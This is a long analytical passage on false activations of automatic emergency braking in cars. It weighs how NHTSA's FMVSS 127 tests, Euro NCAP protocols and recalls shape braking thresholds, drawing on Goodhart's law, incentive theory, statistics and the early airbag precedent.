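False activations can also lead to deaths indirectly, if they make people stop using the system. The carmakers' trade group raised this possibility with NHTSA. If one in ten owners of car B switched off its AEB, all the car Bs together would prevent an average of 1.8 crashes per million kilometres instead of 2.0. That is no better than car A, and the owners who left AEB on would still experience the false activations.

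### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail when people select or optimise for it, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two describe car B well, while the others fit braking only under conditions that the example does not include.

The regressional effect arises because a proxy never matches the goal exactly. Anyone who picks the highest scorers picks partly for the goal and partly for whatever else raises the score, which in a braking test includes luck. If a car has a 98% chance of passing each of NHTSA's 34 crash runs, and the runs are independent, it has about a 50% chance of passing them all, so one of two identical cars may get the tick and the other not. Luck probably matters less than this in practice, because NHTSA found that when a car hit the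 target and the laboratory repeated the condition, the car hit it again at least once in 59 of 60 cases.

A low braking threshold also raises the score, and it is a bigger problem than luck because the buyer gets it with the car. As in the earlier example of the detection curve, a better sensor can raise the score just as much, so a buyer who chooses by scores alone will sometimes get a car with a better sensor and sometimes one with a low threshold.

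The extremal effect appears when people push a proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. On the same curve, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 adds 24 percentage points to the detection rate and 6 to the false-alarm rate. Lowering it again, to 0.5, adds 6 points to the detection rate, which reaches 99%, and 24 to the false-alarm rate. The extra detections may well justify the extra false alarms in the first step but not in the second. A programme that compares poor systems with decent ones could therefore find that higher scores go with greater safety, but that relationship could break down if the programme then demanded perfect scores.

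NHTSA requires cars to avoid every collision, but only in a limited set of test runs, with a clear view of a realistic target on an empty track. That is much easier than avoiding every collision on the road. A weaker system might need a braking threshold so low that it causes many unnecessary stops in order to pass, but a good one may not.

A causal effect occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated for some other reason, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. For example, expensive cars might have both high braking scores and few crashes because their drivers are older and more careful. Raising a cheap car's score would not make its drivers more careful. This could mislead someone who uses crash statistics to check a rating. Car B's problem is different, because braking earlier does prevent more crashes. Its fault is that it also causes crashes.

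The adversarial effect requires someone to exploit the measure for their own aims, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. A carmaker that knew a braking threshold was too low for the road and kept it to get a better score would be doing the same, but there is no documented case of this.

### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, studies a related problem in which an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results. The teacher may spend more time on what the test covers and less on what it doesn't, such as curiosity or clear writing. A stronger reward shifts more time toward the measured tasks, so the employer may do better with weak incentives, or even a fixed salary, than with a generous bonus for those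 tasks.

A simplified version of their result ignores the employee's dislike of risky pay. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth *p* to the employer and a unit of unmeasured work is worth *q*. If the employee gives up *k* units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work, the employer gains only *p* − *kq* from that extra unit, and the reward should reflect that smaller amount.

Here, the measured work is preventing crashes and the unmeasured work is avoiding false activations. One prevented crash is worth 1, so *p* = 1. Car B has 950 more false activations than car A for each extra crash it prevents, so *k* = 950. If one false activation in 500 causes a crash, *q* = 0.002. Switching from car A to car B is then worth 1 − 950 × 0.002 = −0.9, and a rating programme should not reward it. If only one false activation in 5,000 causes a crash, the switch is worth 0.81, and a score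 that ignores false activations overstates its value by about a quarter.

The theory fits braking in one respect, because engineers have limited time. A team that spends a month on the last failed track run can't spend that month looking for false activations in recordings of ordinary driving. As remedies, the theory suggests that a rating programme give less credit for the last few avoided crashes or also measure false activations.

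The comparison with a teacher dividing the day is limited, because lowering the braking threshold takes almost no effort and directly improves one result while worsening the other. A better sensor can also reduce both missed crashes and unnecessary braking. In that case *k* is negative, and preventing crashes deserves a larger reward than its own value suggests. Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for both outcomes but doesn't predict which one carmakers will choose.

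It also matters whether people have reasons other than the score to do the unmeasured task. A teacher may care about curiosity without being paid for it. Carmakers have to worry about customers, regulators and courts, which may give them reasons to prevent needless braking even if the score doesn't measure it.

### Complaints, recalls and lawsuits

A driver who covers 20,000 km a year would have about four false activations a year in car B, and one every five years in car A. Car B's owners would complain, and buyers would hear about it. IIHS told NHTSA that such feedback gives carmakers enough reason to limit false activations, and that the steel-plate test was unnecessary.

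Complaints limit frequent, mostly harmless false activations better than rare, dangerous ones. Suppose a car avoids every test crash, as car B does. If one false activation in 500 causes a crash, the car is less safe than car A when it brakes falsely more than once every 9,100 km or so, which its driver would notice about twice a year. If one in 50 causes a crash, the threshold is once every 50,000 km, or once in two and a half years. Many owners would ignore an error that rare or never experience it.

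NHTSA agreed with IIHS "in theory", but it kept the test because it had received complaints about false activations and opened investigations despite the makers' interest in happy customers. IIHS had cited some of the same investigations to argue against the test. They involved both camera-based and radar-only systems, but only radar-only systems had failed the test, which suggested to IIHS that the test was missing the real problem. Both arguments are sound but incomplete. The investigations show that neither customer pressure nor the steel-plate test has been enough to prevent false activations.

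Some evidence suggests that a car can score well without being oversensitive. In NHTSA's research, one popular model avoided contact in every run at 80 km/h behind a braking car, and the agency had not seen a rise in reports of false activations. However, this is only one model, and owners' reports don't measure how often their cars braked unnecessarily.

Recalls are a stronger restraint, because the maker must repair the cars at its own expense. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that NHTSA should not rely on them. The group said it is unfair to treat false activations as defects if they result from the agency's own standard pushing makers towards more sensitive systems. It compared them to injuries from early airbags, which inflated with great force. Regulators dealt with those injuries by changing the airbag standard.

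NHTSA rejected the comparison with early airbags. Those airbags could injure people even when they worked as designed, because the standard required them to inflate quickly, whereas no standard requires a car to brake without reason. The agency thought false activations were more like airbag inflators that burst, which are engineering failures in trying to meet a requirement. It added that a manufacturer's good intentions don't protect it from a recall. It also thought investigations were better suited than a fixed test to errors that occur in so many different circumstances.

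That last point is persuasive, but investigations are slow. Hyundai's recall came 16 months after the company began looking into an owner's complaint. A high score, by contrast, can help sell a car from the start, so a maker might expect to benefit from it well before paying for a recall. The maker may never have to pay for one if the errors are too rare to form a pattern.

Lawsuits work even more slowly, and their effect on thresholds is harder to predict. In the United States, people hurt in a crash can sue the maker over a defective design, and meeting a federal safety standard does not by itself exempt the maker. This may well push thresholds up, because the car is plainly at fault when it brakes for nothing, whereas the driver usually shares the blame when it fails to brake. But courts in many states presume that a driver who runs into the car in front was following too closely, so after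 a false activation on a busy road, the driver behind may be blamed first.

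## Tests that check whether a car brakes without cause

In a false-activation test, a laboratory drives a car towards something harmless and checks that it doesn't brake. This can reveal false activations before the car goes on sale, whereas recalls and lawsuits come only after drivers have experienced them. Such tests are rare, and each covers one kind of mistake. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out two in FMVSS 127, one with a steel plate and one with a pair of parked cars.

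### The steel plate

Road crews lay steel plates over open trenches so that traffic can pass. A plate is safe to drive over, but it reflects radar strongly, and many car radars measure height poorly. As a result, a plate's echo can resemble a stationary car's.

The test plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, and it lies flat in the middle of the car's path. The car approaches in daylight at 80 km/h. Starting five seconds (111 metres) from the plate, the driver keeps the speed to within 1.6 km/h and the path to within 0.3 metres. The run ends when the car crosses the near edge of the plate or stops before it.

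The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to its deceleration. Full emergency braking on a dry road is about 0.9 g. The limit applies to peak deceleration, not speed lost, so a car could brake at 0.24 g for the last two seconds, slowing from 80 to about 63 km/h, and still pass. In its crash tests, the standard treats automatic braking as having begun once deceleration reaches 0.15 g, so a car can pass the steel-plate test while braking by the standard's own definition. NHTSA's rating uses the same speed and limit for its own steel-plate runs.

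Some allowance for slowing is reasonable. If the car gives a warning, the driver has to release the accelerator, and the car then slows a little without braking. An electric car may slow noticeably as its motor recovers energy. A limit close to zero could fail a car that never applied its brakes.

Another version of the test checks the system that strengthens a driver's braking. The accelerator is released 2.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate. At 1.1 seconds before the plate, a controller presses the brake pedal hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. The car fails if it adds another 0.25 g, for a total of 0.65 g. A car that mistakes the plate for an obstacle may treat moderate braking as too weak for an emergency and add force the driver did not want.

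### The gap between two parked cars

The other test in FMVSS 127 checks whether the car can distinguish an object beside its path from one in its path. Two stationary dummy cars stand side by side, with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels, and the test car drives through the middle of the gap at 80 km/h. Drivers meet a similar situation on streets with cars parked along both sides. The 0.25 g limit applies again, with and without the driver braking. The run ends when the back of the test car has passed the front of the dummies.

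A car 1.9 metres wide has about 1.3 metres to spare on each side. At 80 km/h, it would need to start braking hard about 27 metres before an obstacle to stop in time. At that distance, the software would wrongly predict a collision with one of the dummies only if it misjudged the car's direction by nearly 3 degrees, which is a large error on a straight track. If the system acts on predictions three seconds ahead, when the dummies are 67 metres away, an error of about 1 degree is enough. The test is therefore harder for a car that brakes very early, as a false-activation test should be.

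The original version of UN Regulation 131, which covers lorries and buses, included a similar run at 50 km/h with the same gap. A vehicle failed if it even warned the driver. FMVSS 127 limits only the braking, so a car that warns the driver on every run can pass.

Both American tests take place on a straight road, in daylight and at a single speed, and neither involves a pedestrian. The standard requires AEB to work for vehicles at speeds up to 145 km/h and for pedestrians in the dark, but it has no false-activation test for either case. It also has no test like Honda's example of the car parked on a bend.

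UN Regulation 152, under which the European Union, Japan and many other countries approve AEB on cars and vans, comes closer to that example. It requires makers to design their systems to avoid braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision, and to demonstrate this to the approval authority. An appendix describes situations for checking this. In one, the test car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming car that has stopped. In another, the car ahead slows and turns off while the test car goes straight on. In a third, the test car approaches a tight bend with a vehicle or a person behind the guard rail, directly ahead of it until the road turns.

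A radar that measures height well would solve the steel-plate problem but would not help much here, because the car has correctly detected real objects. The difficulty is predicting where everyone will go. These situations are also more common than steel plates, so a car that handles them badly will annoy its driver sooner.

### Euro NCAP's dossier

Euro NCAP has no fixed false-activation test for braking, but it does ask carmakers for evidence. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) includes this rule in the scoring of head-on collisions. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by more than 35 km/h before the impact, its maker must submit a dossier showing that the system has a low rate of false positives in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this with "true negative" scenarios, in which the car should do nothing.

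This rule makes sense for head-on collisions. Suppose two cars approach each other, each travelling at 60 km/h, and one must slow by 35 km/h before impact. Braking at 9 metres per second squared, it needs 1.1 seconds, so it must start braking when the cars are about 31 metres apart. On a winding two-lane road, cars that will pass each other safely often point straight at each other at that distance. Drivers would not tolerate a system that braked for every such car, but a system that waits until a collision is certain would slow the car less and earn fewer points.

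The weakness is that the protocol does not define "low". It sets no maximum rate and no minimum driving distance, and it leaves the checks to Euro NCAP's discretion. The maker is the right party to ask because it has far more driving data than any laboratory, but it also chooses what to present. If the dossier is convincing, the car keeps its points, but a car with half as many false activations earns no extra points.

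The same protocol also lets makers reduce unwanted braking by linking AEB to a camera that watches the driver. When the driver is attentive, the car may warn later. In the extended part of the test range, which covers higher speeds and smaller overlaps, it need not intervene. When the driver is distracted, it must do at least as well as the maker predicted. The laboratory tests these cars with a distracted driver or with the camera covered, so makers lose no points by making the system less sensitive for attentive drivers.

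This partly answers Porsche's objection about drivers who have already seen a pedestrian and plan to steer around them. But the car then relies on the camera to detect correctly whether the driver is paying attention. If the camera stops working, the car must return to its normal sensitivity within a second.

### The 3-second limit and driver acceptance

Euro NCAP has limited how early a car needs to react in its lane-departure tests. In these tests, the car drifts out of its lane towards an oncoming or overtaking vehicle, and the system has to steer it back. The designers wanted to vary the point at which the two vehicles would collide. Palao and colleagues report that varying it caused the largest drop in performance, particularly with oncoming vehicles, because the car had to detect and classify the other vehicle sooner and from further away.

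A maker could respond by making the system steer at the first hint of danger. To avoid encouraging that, the designers kept the time to collision below 3 seconds when the car crosses the line. If both vehicles are travelling towards each other at 100 km/h, they are then less than 167 metres apart. A car loses no points for steering earlier, but it doesn't have to do so to earn them. The rule removes one incentive for oversensitivity without adding test runs.

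Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) also awards up to 5 points for "driver acceptance", but these are for steering, not for avoiding needless braking. Two of the points depend on how easily the driver can override the system and how smoothly it acts. Holding the wheel against it must take no more than 3 newton metres of torque, with a tolerance of 0.5. The maker must also limit either how quickly the wheel turns or how the car moves as it corrects its path. The wheel may turn at up to 20 degrees a second if the car is drifting sideways at 0.2 metres a second, and at up to 40 if it is drifting at 0.6. The other three points are for adapting the steering to the driver's state.

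These rules mostly concern how a correction feels, and only the link to the driver's state relates to whether the correction was necessary. They still show that a rating programme can measure annoyance and give points for avoiding it. Euro NCAP has no similar score for sudden braking.

### The 2,000-kilometre drive

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also assessed cars on public roads. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires at least 2,000 km of driving across three to five countries, with at least a fifth of the distance in each and at least a tenth of the driving at night. Until 2025 the route was 100 km long, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?* gives the new distance as about 1,200 miles (roughly 1,930 km), while ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Ivex, a company that helped to develop the drives, as planning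 2,000 to 5,000 km on routes unknown to the carmakers.

The drive mainly tests whether the car displays the correct speed limit, which is worth 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance. The laboratory also checks how cruise control responds to features such as bends and roundabouts. No points depend on false activations of AEB, and Euro NCAP still tests AEB on the track.

Euro NCAP intends to look for false braking. Adriano Palao, who manages its work on driver assistance, told Autocar that one of the questions was "Were there any false braking events?" In What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*, he said that the test cars would use lidar to monitor the road around them and identify braking without cause, and that Euro NCAP would share its findings with the carmakers. He was talking about adaptive cruise control, but the same equipment could record a false activation of AEB. What Car? also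 reports that the new ratings cover how readily AEB intervenes in normal driving, although the protocol for the road drive gives no points for this.

Neither the protocol for frontal collisions nor the one for the road drive deducts points for needless braking. Sharing the findings with makers may still help, because a maker can correct a fault it learns about. But buyers who compare star ratings won't see which cars brake needlessly.

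The drive's mix of roads is poor for testing AEB, though it may suit a test of speed limits. In each country, at least 60% of the distance must be on motorways and only 5 to 10% in towns, so a 2,000 km drive includes 100 to 200 km of urban roads. The system that Betschinske and Peters simulated often called for braking at intersections but never on the motorway, so most of what such a drive could reveal about false activations would come from a small part of the route.

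### How far a car has to drive

Even with a better choice of roads, 2,000 km would be too short to show that false activations are rare. Suppose a car brakes falsely *r* times per kilometre on average, and each false activation is independent of the others. Its chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*), which is about 5% when *rn* equals 3. So if a car drives *n* kilometres without a false activation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/*n* per kilometre, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

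To show that a car brakes without cause less than once per 100,000 km, a tester would have to drive it 300,000 km without a false activation. What Car? reports that Euro NCAP's drive should take five days. At that pace, 300,000 km would take one car 750 days.

If a car drives 2,000 km without braking needlessly, that shows only that its rate of needless braking is below about once per 670 km. A car at that limit, driven 20,000 km a year, would brake needlessly about 30 times a year.

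| True rate of false activations | Chance of none in 2,000 km | Chance of none in 300,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 km | 14% | Practically zero |
| One per 5,000 km | 67% | Practically zero |
| One per 10,000 km | 82% | Practically zero |
| One per 100,000 km | 98% | 5% |
| One per 1,000,000 km | 99.8% | 74% |

The second and fourth rows show the invented cars B and A from the earlier example. If a tester thought a car equally likely to be A or B, a clean 2,000 km drive would raise the probability that it was A from 50% to only 59%.

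Suppose Euro NCAP took points away from any car that braked falsely during the drive. Car A would lose points 2% of the time and car B 33% of the time. The worse car would escape the penalty two-thirds of the time and the better one would occasionally get it, which is a fair reason not to put much weight on a single drive. But across its whole range, a maker would expect to lose points about 17 times as often with cars like B as with cars like A, so even an unreliable penalty would give it a reason to prefer cars like A.

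The longer test has the opposite problem. A car that brakes falsely once per 100,000 km on average is almost certain to do so during a 300,000 km drive, and so is a slightly better car. To have an 80% chance of finishing without a false activation, a car would need a rate of about one per 1.3 million km, which is 13 times better than the limit of one per 100,000 km. A tester could allow one false activation, but the test would then need to cover about 474,000 km.

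The calculation also assumes that false activations happen at random. If a car brakes without cause at one bridge, a driver who crosses it every day will have hundreds of false activations a year, and a driver who never crosses it will have none. Repeating a route therefore adds less information than driving the same distance on new roads. Varied roads matter as much as distance, and Euro NCAP helps to vary them by choosing the countries at random. After a software update, the kilometres already driven are evidence about the old version.

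Testers can learn more from short drives by combining the results. Palao and colleagues note that Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025. If 120 cars each drove 2,000 km, for a total of 240,000 km, and none braked falsely, the average rate of false braking would be below about one per 80,000 km. Testers would learn little about any single model, but they could see whether new cars as a group were getting worse, or whether cars using one supplier's system did worse than the rest.

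Cars that people already own cover these distances very quickly. If 10,000 owners of a model each drive 20,000 km a year, they cover 300,000 km in about 13 hours. As an alternative to its track tests, NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data about their automatic braking. Investigators could then use all this driving to count activations instead of waiting for complaints. Someone would still have to decide which activations were false. At one false activation per 100,000 km, those 10,000 cars would produce 2,000 false activations a year.

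NHTSA's other alternative was to have makers document that they had followed a recognised engineering process for preventing false activations. Documents can cover far more situations than a track test can, including bends, bridges and bad weather. But they don't show how the car behaves, and a team could follow a careful process and still set the threshold for braking too low.

The final standard requires neither of these. It keeps the two track tests from the 2023 proposal, which any laboratory can repeat and which give a clear result. It could have required the stored data as well, since records from the road can reveal faults that nobody thought to include in the track tests, which can catch known faults before a car goes on sale.

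### Learning the plate

The rule of three also applies to runs on a track, but only for the situation tested. If a car drove over the steel plate 300 times without braking, a tester could be confident that it would brake for that plate less than 1% of the time, but would learn nothing about how the car responds to overhead signs.

If a car fails the plate test during development, its engineers could fit a radar that measures height, which would help with plates, manhole covers and overhead signs. Or they could record a few hundred approaches to the plate, label them as harmless and retrain the software on them. The car would then pass, but the software might have learned only to recognise a steel rectangle of a certain size, lying lengthwise on a dry road in daylight.

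The better radar moves the whole detection curve described earlier, while the retraining corrects the car's response to only one harmless situation. Suppose the car meets ten kinds of harmless object equally often and brakes for each of them 6.7% of the time. If it stops braking for the plate, its average rate of needless braking falls only to 6.0%, but it goes from occasionally failing the test to reliably passing it.

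FMVSS 127 makes this kind of learning easier than it needs to be. In its crash tests, the tester may vary the speed, the gap and how hard the car in front brakes. In the false-activation tests, the speed is always 80 km/h and the plate always has the same dimensions, so a maker knows the exact conditions in advance.

A car that ignored every stationary object at 80 km/h would pass the plate test but fail the crash tests, because it would hit the stationary dummy car at the same speed. To pass both, the software has to distinguish a plate from a car. The two differ so much in height, shape and appearance that many different rules would work. For example, software that brakes for everything except flat steel will pass, but it will also brake for an overhead sign. A rule of braking only for things shaped like the back of a car will work too, but a car that follows it may hit an overturned lorry.

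No one has documented a car that learned the plate in this way. The closest case concerns steering. Carsales reported that Euro NCAP had accused some makers of tuning their lane-keeping systems to its test protocols instead of making them work safely on real roads. Euro NCAP's manager for driver assistance told Auto Express that the ratings are like any game with rules, where "you can find a trick to beat it". His remedy was to add variation to the tests.

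The same remedy would work for the steel plate. A laboratory could turn it sideways, use two plates or a smaller one, wet the surface, or change the speed. These changes would help show whether a car can tell flat objects from tall ones or has only learned to ignore one particular plate. Each would add a run or two, which is far less work than driving another 100,000 km.

NHTSA describes its two scenarios as a minimum, accepts that they are not comprehensive, and relies on its powers over defects for the rest. The tests are worth having because a car that brakes hard for a trench plate should not be on sale, and a short track test can keep it off the market. They are less help to someone choosing between two new cars, because those with cameras have so far all passed NHTSA's steel-plate test.

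## Whether the strict United States rule would cause more false braking

FMVSS 127 combines demanding crash tests with two narrow false-activation tests, so a carmaker might comply by making its cars brake more readily. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota and Volkswagen told NHTSA in 2024 that this would happen and would cause more rear-end collisions. NHTSA replied that they had no evidence. Neither side has measured how the rule would change the rate of false activations.

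### What the rule demands

A car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and up to 100 km/h when a robot also presses the brake pedal. Any contact is a failure, even at walking pace, and the car doesn't get another attempt.

NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 non-fatal injuries. It wanted high test speeds because carmakers' voluntary pledge to fit AEB covered only low-speed braking, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h.

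The carmakers asked NHTSA to allow repeat runs, for example by passing a car that avoided contact in five runs out of seven. They noted that the older American standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts. NHTSA answered that that standard allows them because a human test driver normally needs three or four stops to get the best out of the brakes. In the AEB tests, the car or a robot does the braking, so there is no driver error to allow for.

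Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and the Alliance asked for lower test speeds. NHTSA refused all these requests in November 2024.

### The carmakers' case

The carmakers mainly argued that higher test speeds force a car to start braking earlier, on weaker evidence. The Alliance predicted in its petition that the rule would "induce new incremental rear-end collisions" (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*), because drivers behind would not expect the car in front to brake.

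Toyota accepted that better software could account for bends and parked cars. But it said no system can detect what the driver ahead intends to do, and that early braking would seem unnatural to everyone nearby. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change direction to avoid a collision after the car has begun to brake.

Honda, Nissan, Stellantis and Bosch also thought the requirements were too strict, though Bosch supported having a rule. The motorists' association AAA backed the ban on contact, as did the sensor makers Luminar and Adasky. IIHS urged NHTSA to bring the rule into effect before 2029. A strict rule would raise carmakers' costs and sensor companies' sales, so the arguments matter more than the number of supporters on each side.

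The Alliance's most specific evidence was a simulation of a pedestrian coming out from behind an obstruction. In one version, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid hitting the pedestrian. The Alliance argued that a human driver following the car could not react that fast and would probably rear-end it.

If both cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the driver behind can avoid a crash by reacting within the time gap between them. The median gap that Mobileye cited gives that driver 1.74 seconds, rather than 0.35. Someone following half a second behind would probably hit the car in front, but the same would happen if an alert human driver had braked for the pedestrian. The pedestrian is also real, so the braking isn't a false activation.

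The simulation does raise a different problem, because a car with only 0.35 seconds to respond has almost no time for a filter like the 0.3-second delay in Betschinske and Peters's system. Its maker would have to either use sensors good enough to work without the delay, or shorten the delay and let more false detections through.

### Which demands make cars brake earlier

The stopping formula gives a rough idea of how much each of the carmakers' requests would help. A car that approaches a stationary dummy at 80 km/h and can slow at 9 metres per second squared needs 27.4 metres to stop and 27.0 metres to slow to 10 km/h. Allowing contact at 10 km/h would therefore let it start braking only 0.4 metres, or 0.02 seconds, later.

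Repeat runs would make more difference, because a car that must pass every run has to allow for its worst one. The Alliance cited NHTSA tests of three vehicles in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If this time varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, a car must on average start braking about 0.15 seconds before the last possible moment to have a 99% chance of passing seven runs out of seven. For the same chance of passing at least five out of seven, 0.07 seconds is enough.

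| Change to the rule | How much later the car could brake |
|---|---|
| Allow contact at up to 10 km/h | 0.02 s |
| Require five passes in seven runs instead of seven | 0.08 s |
| Lower the test speed from 80 to 60 km/h | 0.3 s |

These figures depend on the assumptions, but the differences between them are large. Toyota and Volkswagen presented allowing low-speed contact as a way to limit false activations, but it would hardly change when a car has to brake. It would mainly let cars pass despite a light impact. NHTSA was therefore right to object that nobody had shown why banning contact would cause more false activations than allowing it at up to 10 km/h. The carmakers' concern is much more plausible when applied to the test speeds.

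The Alliance also said that test results would vary with the track and the weather. A road surface grips less when it is hot, and the Alliance estimated that such conditions could change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. NHTSA replied that repeat runs wouldn't solve this, because a track stays much the same between runs. That is a good reason not to require repeat runs, but a maker still has to design for the hottest track on which NHTSA may test. At 100 km/h, an extra 2.6 metres means braking about 0.09 seconds earlier.

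### NHTSA's evidence

NHTSA called the predicted rise in false activations speculative. Carmakers had given the agency no data on how likely or how large an increase might be, and it knew of no other source of such data. The agency said the law required it to acknowledge uncertainty and explain its choice, not to remove all doubt.

This is a fair criticism of the carmakers, who are better placed than NHTSA to produce a figure. A carmaker can replay recordings of ordinary driving through its software with different thresholds and count how often the car would have braked. Even a rough comparison between a current system and one tuned to pass the new tests would have made their case much stronger.

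NHTSA had no figure either. Its economic analysis assumed that cars built to the new rule would brake falsely as often as current cars do, so false activations added nothing to the rule's costs. The agency acknowledged that dropping this assumption would reduce the estimated benefits.

The assumption that false activations will stay constant favours the rule, because NHTSA also assumes, in estimating the benefits, that the average car will improve to match the best performer in its tests. Both assumptions can hold only if every carmaker improves detection through better sensors or software, rather than by lowering the threshold for braking. That may turn out to be true, but the carmakers disputed it, so the analysis can't be used as evidence against them.

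NHTSA added that nearly all new cars already have AEB, so requiring it would cause few additional problems. This argument is weak because the rule's benefits come from making existing systems perform better, and the carmakers were concerned about how the systems would do that.

#### The cost of being wrong

NHTSA also argued that its conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong, because it estimated the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs. At the lower ratio, extra false activations would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. An increase that large seems unlikely to go unnoticed.

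However, that calculation compares the strict rule with having no rule, and the carmakers were asking for a milder one. The choice between the strict and milder rules depends on how much more safety the strict one provides.

For pedestrians, NHTSA estimated that allowing contact at low speed would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death. The agency valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian braking.

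A fairly small rise in rear-end crashes could cause as many injuries. NHTSA put the chance of a minor injury at 21.9% in a rear-end crash with a speed difference of 10 mph (16 km/h). If each crash puts one person at risk, about 10,000 extra crashes would cause 2,192 minor injuries. The United States averaged 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year between 2016 and 2019, so 10,000 more would be an increase of about 0.6%.

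That comparison leaves out the benefit of avoiding light contact with other vehicles, which NHTSA considered real but could not estimate precisely. Making cars brake 0.02 seconds earlier also seems unlikely to cause 10,000 crashes. The ban on contact therefore looks defensible. It is not yet clear that the highest test speeds are defensible, because they require much earlier braking and NHTSA did not estimate the extra false activations that might result.

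#### The car that nearly passed

NHTSA's best evidence that makers could meet the rule was the 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, which was already on sale. It hit the target at about 5 km/h or less in three of the five runs in which the car ahead braked hard, and it avoided contact in every other run. The agency noted that the car cost less than the average new vehicle and that Toyota had not designed it for these tests.

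NHTSA concluded that the Corolla could meet the requirements, but a rule that forbids any contact would fail a car that touches the target in three of five runs. The Corolla would have passed every run under the 10 km/h limit that Toyota and Volkswagen proposed. Another car avoided contact in all five of the hardest runs but not in all the other tests, so none of the six cars passed every test.

The rule can still be reasonable, because American law allows NHTSA to set standards that force makers to develop better technology. The agency pointed to rapid progress in IIHS tests where vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. Only 10% of 2023 models avoided hitting it in every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models.

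That jump was a good chance to test the carmakers' forecast. If avoiding more crashes generally means braking falsely more often, the 2024 models should have had more false activations than the 2023 models. The rate should have stayed level or fallen if makers had simply improved their systems. Neither the carmakers nor NHTSA offered a comparison of the two model years' false activations.

#### Fixing bad systems afterwards

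NHTSA said it could order makers to fix their cars if they choose too low a threshold. The agency told Boigon in August 2024 that it had opened 12 investigations of AEB since 2014, seven of which were still open. Over the same period there had been 28 recalls involving systems that prevent frontal collisions.

These figures show that NHTSA uses its powers, though not every recall concerned false braking. They also show that AEB had problems before any federal standard required it, so the new rule would not be the only reason for false activations. But a defect investigation is better at finding one unusually bad model than a slight rise across all new cars, which could happen if every maker lowered its braking threshold a little to pass the same tests.

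### The air bag precedent

In the case of early air bags, which the Alliance offered as a parallel, a federal safety standard did contribute to deaths.

The original standard required an air bag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash into a barrier at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). An unbelted person flies forward quickly, so the bag had to inflate fast and with great force. In a minor crash, that force could kill someone sitting close to it, such as a child in the front seat or a short driver near the steering wheel. By spring 2000, NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed more than 150 people, over half of them children, and estimated that air bags had saved roughly 5,000.

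In March 1997 NHTSA allowed carmakers to replace the barrier crash test for unbelted dummies with a milder test, in which a sled suddenly changes the car's speed without crashing it. Carmakers could pass this test with less powerful airbags, and NHTSA expected them to reduce the power by about 20 to 35%. The agency later found that the redesigned airbags killed far fewer children and protected adults about as well as the earlier ones.

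In May 2000, a further rule required tests with dummies representing infants, young children and small women. For the child dummies, a maker could either prevent the airbag from inflating or make it inflate gently enough to be low-risk. NHTSA explained that makers could not mix the two approaches for the same dummy, such as by switching the airbag off for an infant facing backwards and relying on gentle inflation for one facing forwards.

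The technology arrived more slowly than planned. According to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*, two suppliers abandoned devices they had intended to sell to carmakers. The agency then proposed lowering the share of each maker's vehicles that had to comply in the first year, which began in September 2003, from 35% to 20%.

The first air bag standard had much the same gap as a braking test in which every run ends at a dummy. It measured how well a bag protected one kind of person, but not the harm it could do to others. Regulators eventually reduced the force the standard required and added tests for those other people. FMVSS 127 at least includes false-activation tests from the start.

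#### Whether the comparison holds

NHTSA rejected the comparison with air bags because the old air bag standard required forceful bags, whereas FMVSS 127 does not require false braking. It added that it had not treated older bags as defective when it began to require better ones.

Even if FMVSS 127 leads to more false braking, it doesn't require any, and that difference matters legally. A car could pass every test in the rule without ever braking falsely on the road, so a maker whose cars often brake falsely can't claim that the rule required it.

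The distinction is less convincing as a prediction of what makers will do. The old standard required a result that makers could achieve at the time only with a forceful airbag. NHTSA noted that later technology could vary the force to reduce injuries, so the danger came from the standard combined with the equipment then available.

The same could happen with braking. If carmakers can pass the tests with better sensors and software, false activations are avoidable mistakes, as NHTSA says. If some can pass only by lowering the threshold for braking, the rule will cause more false activations even though it doesn't require them. Whether the air bag comparison holds therefore depends on what the technology can do by the deadline, which can't be determined from what the standard legally requires.

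Some practical differences between automatic braking and air bags favour NHTSA. A maker can often correct braking software with an update, while replacing an air bag means working on each car. Most false activations don't cause a crash, whereas a forceful air bag was dangerous whenever it inflated against a child. But an increase in crashes caused by needless braking might take longer to notice, because they can look like any other rear-end collision. Investigators could usually tell when an air bag had killed someone in a minor crash.

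### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

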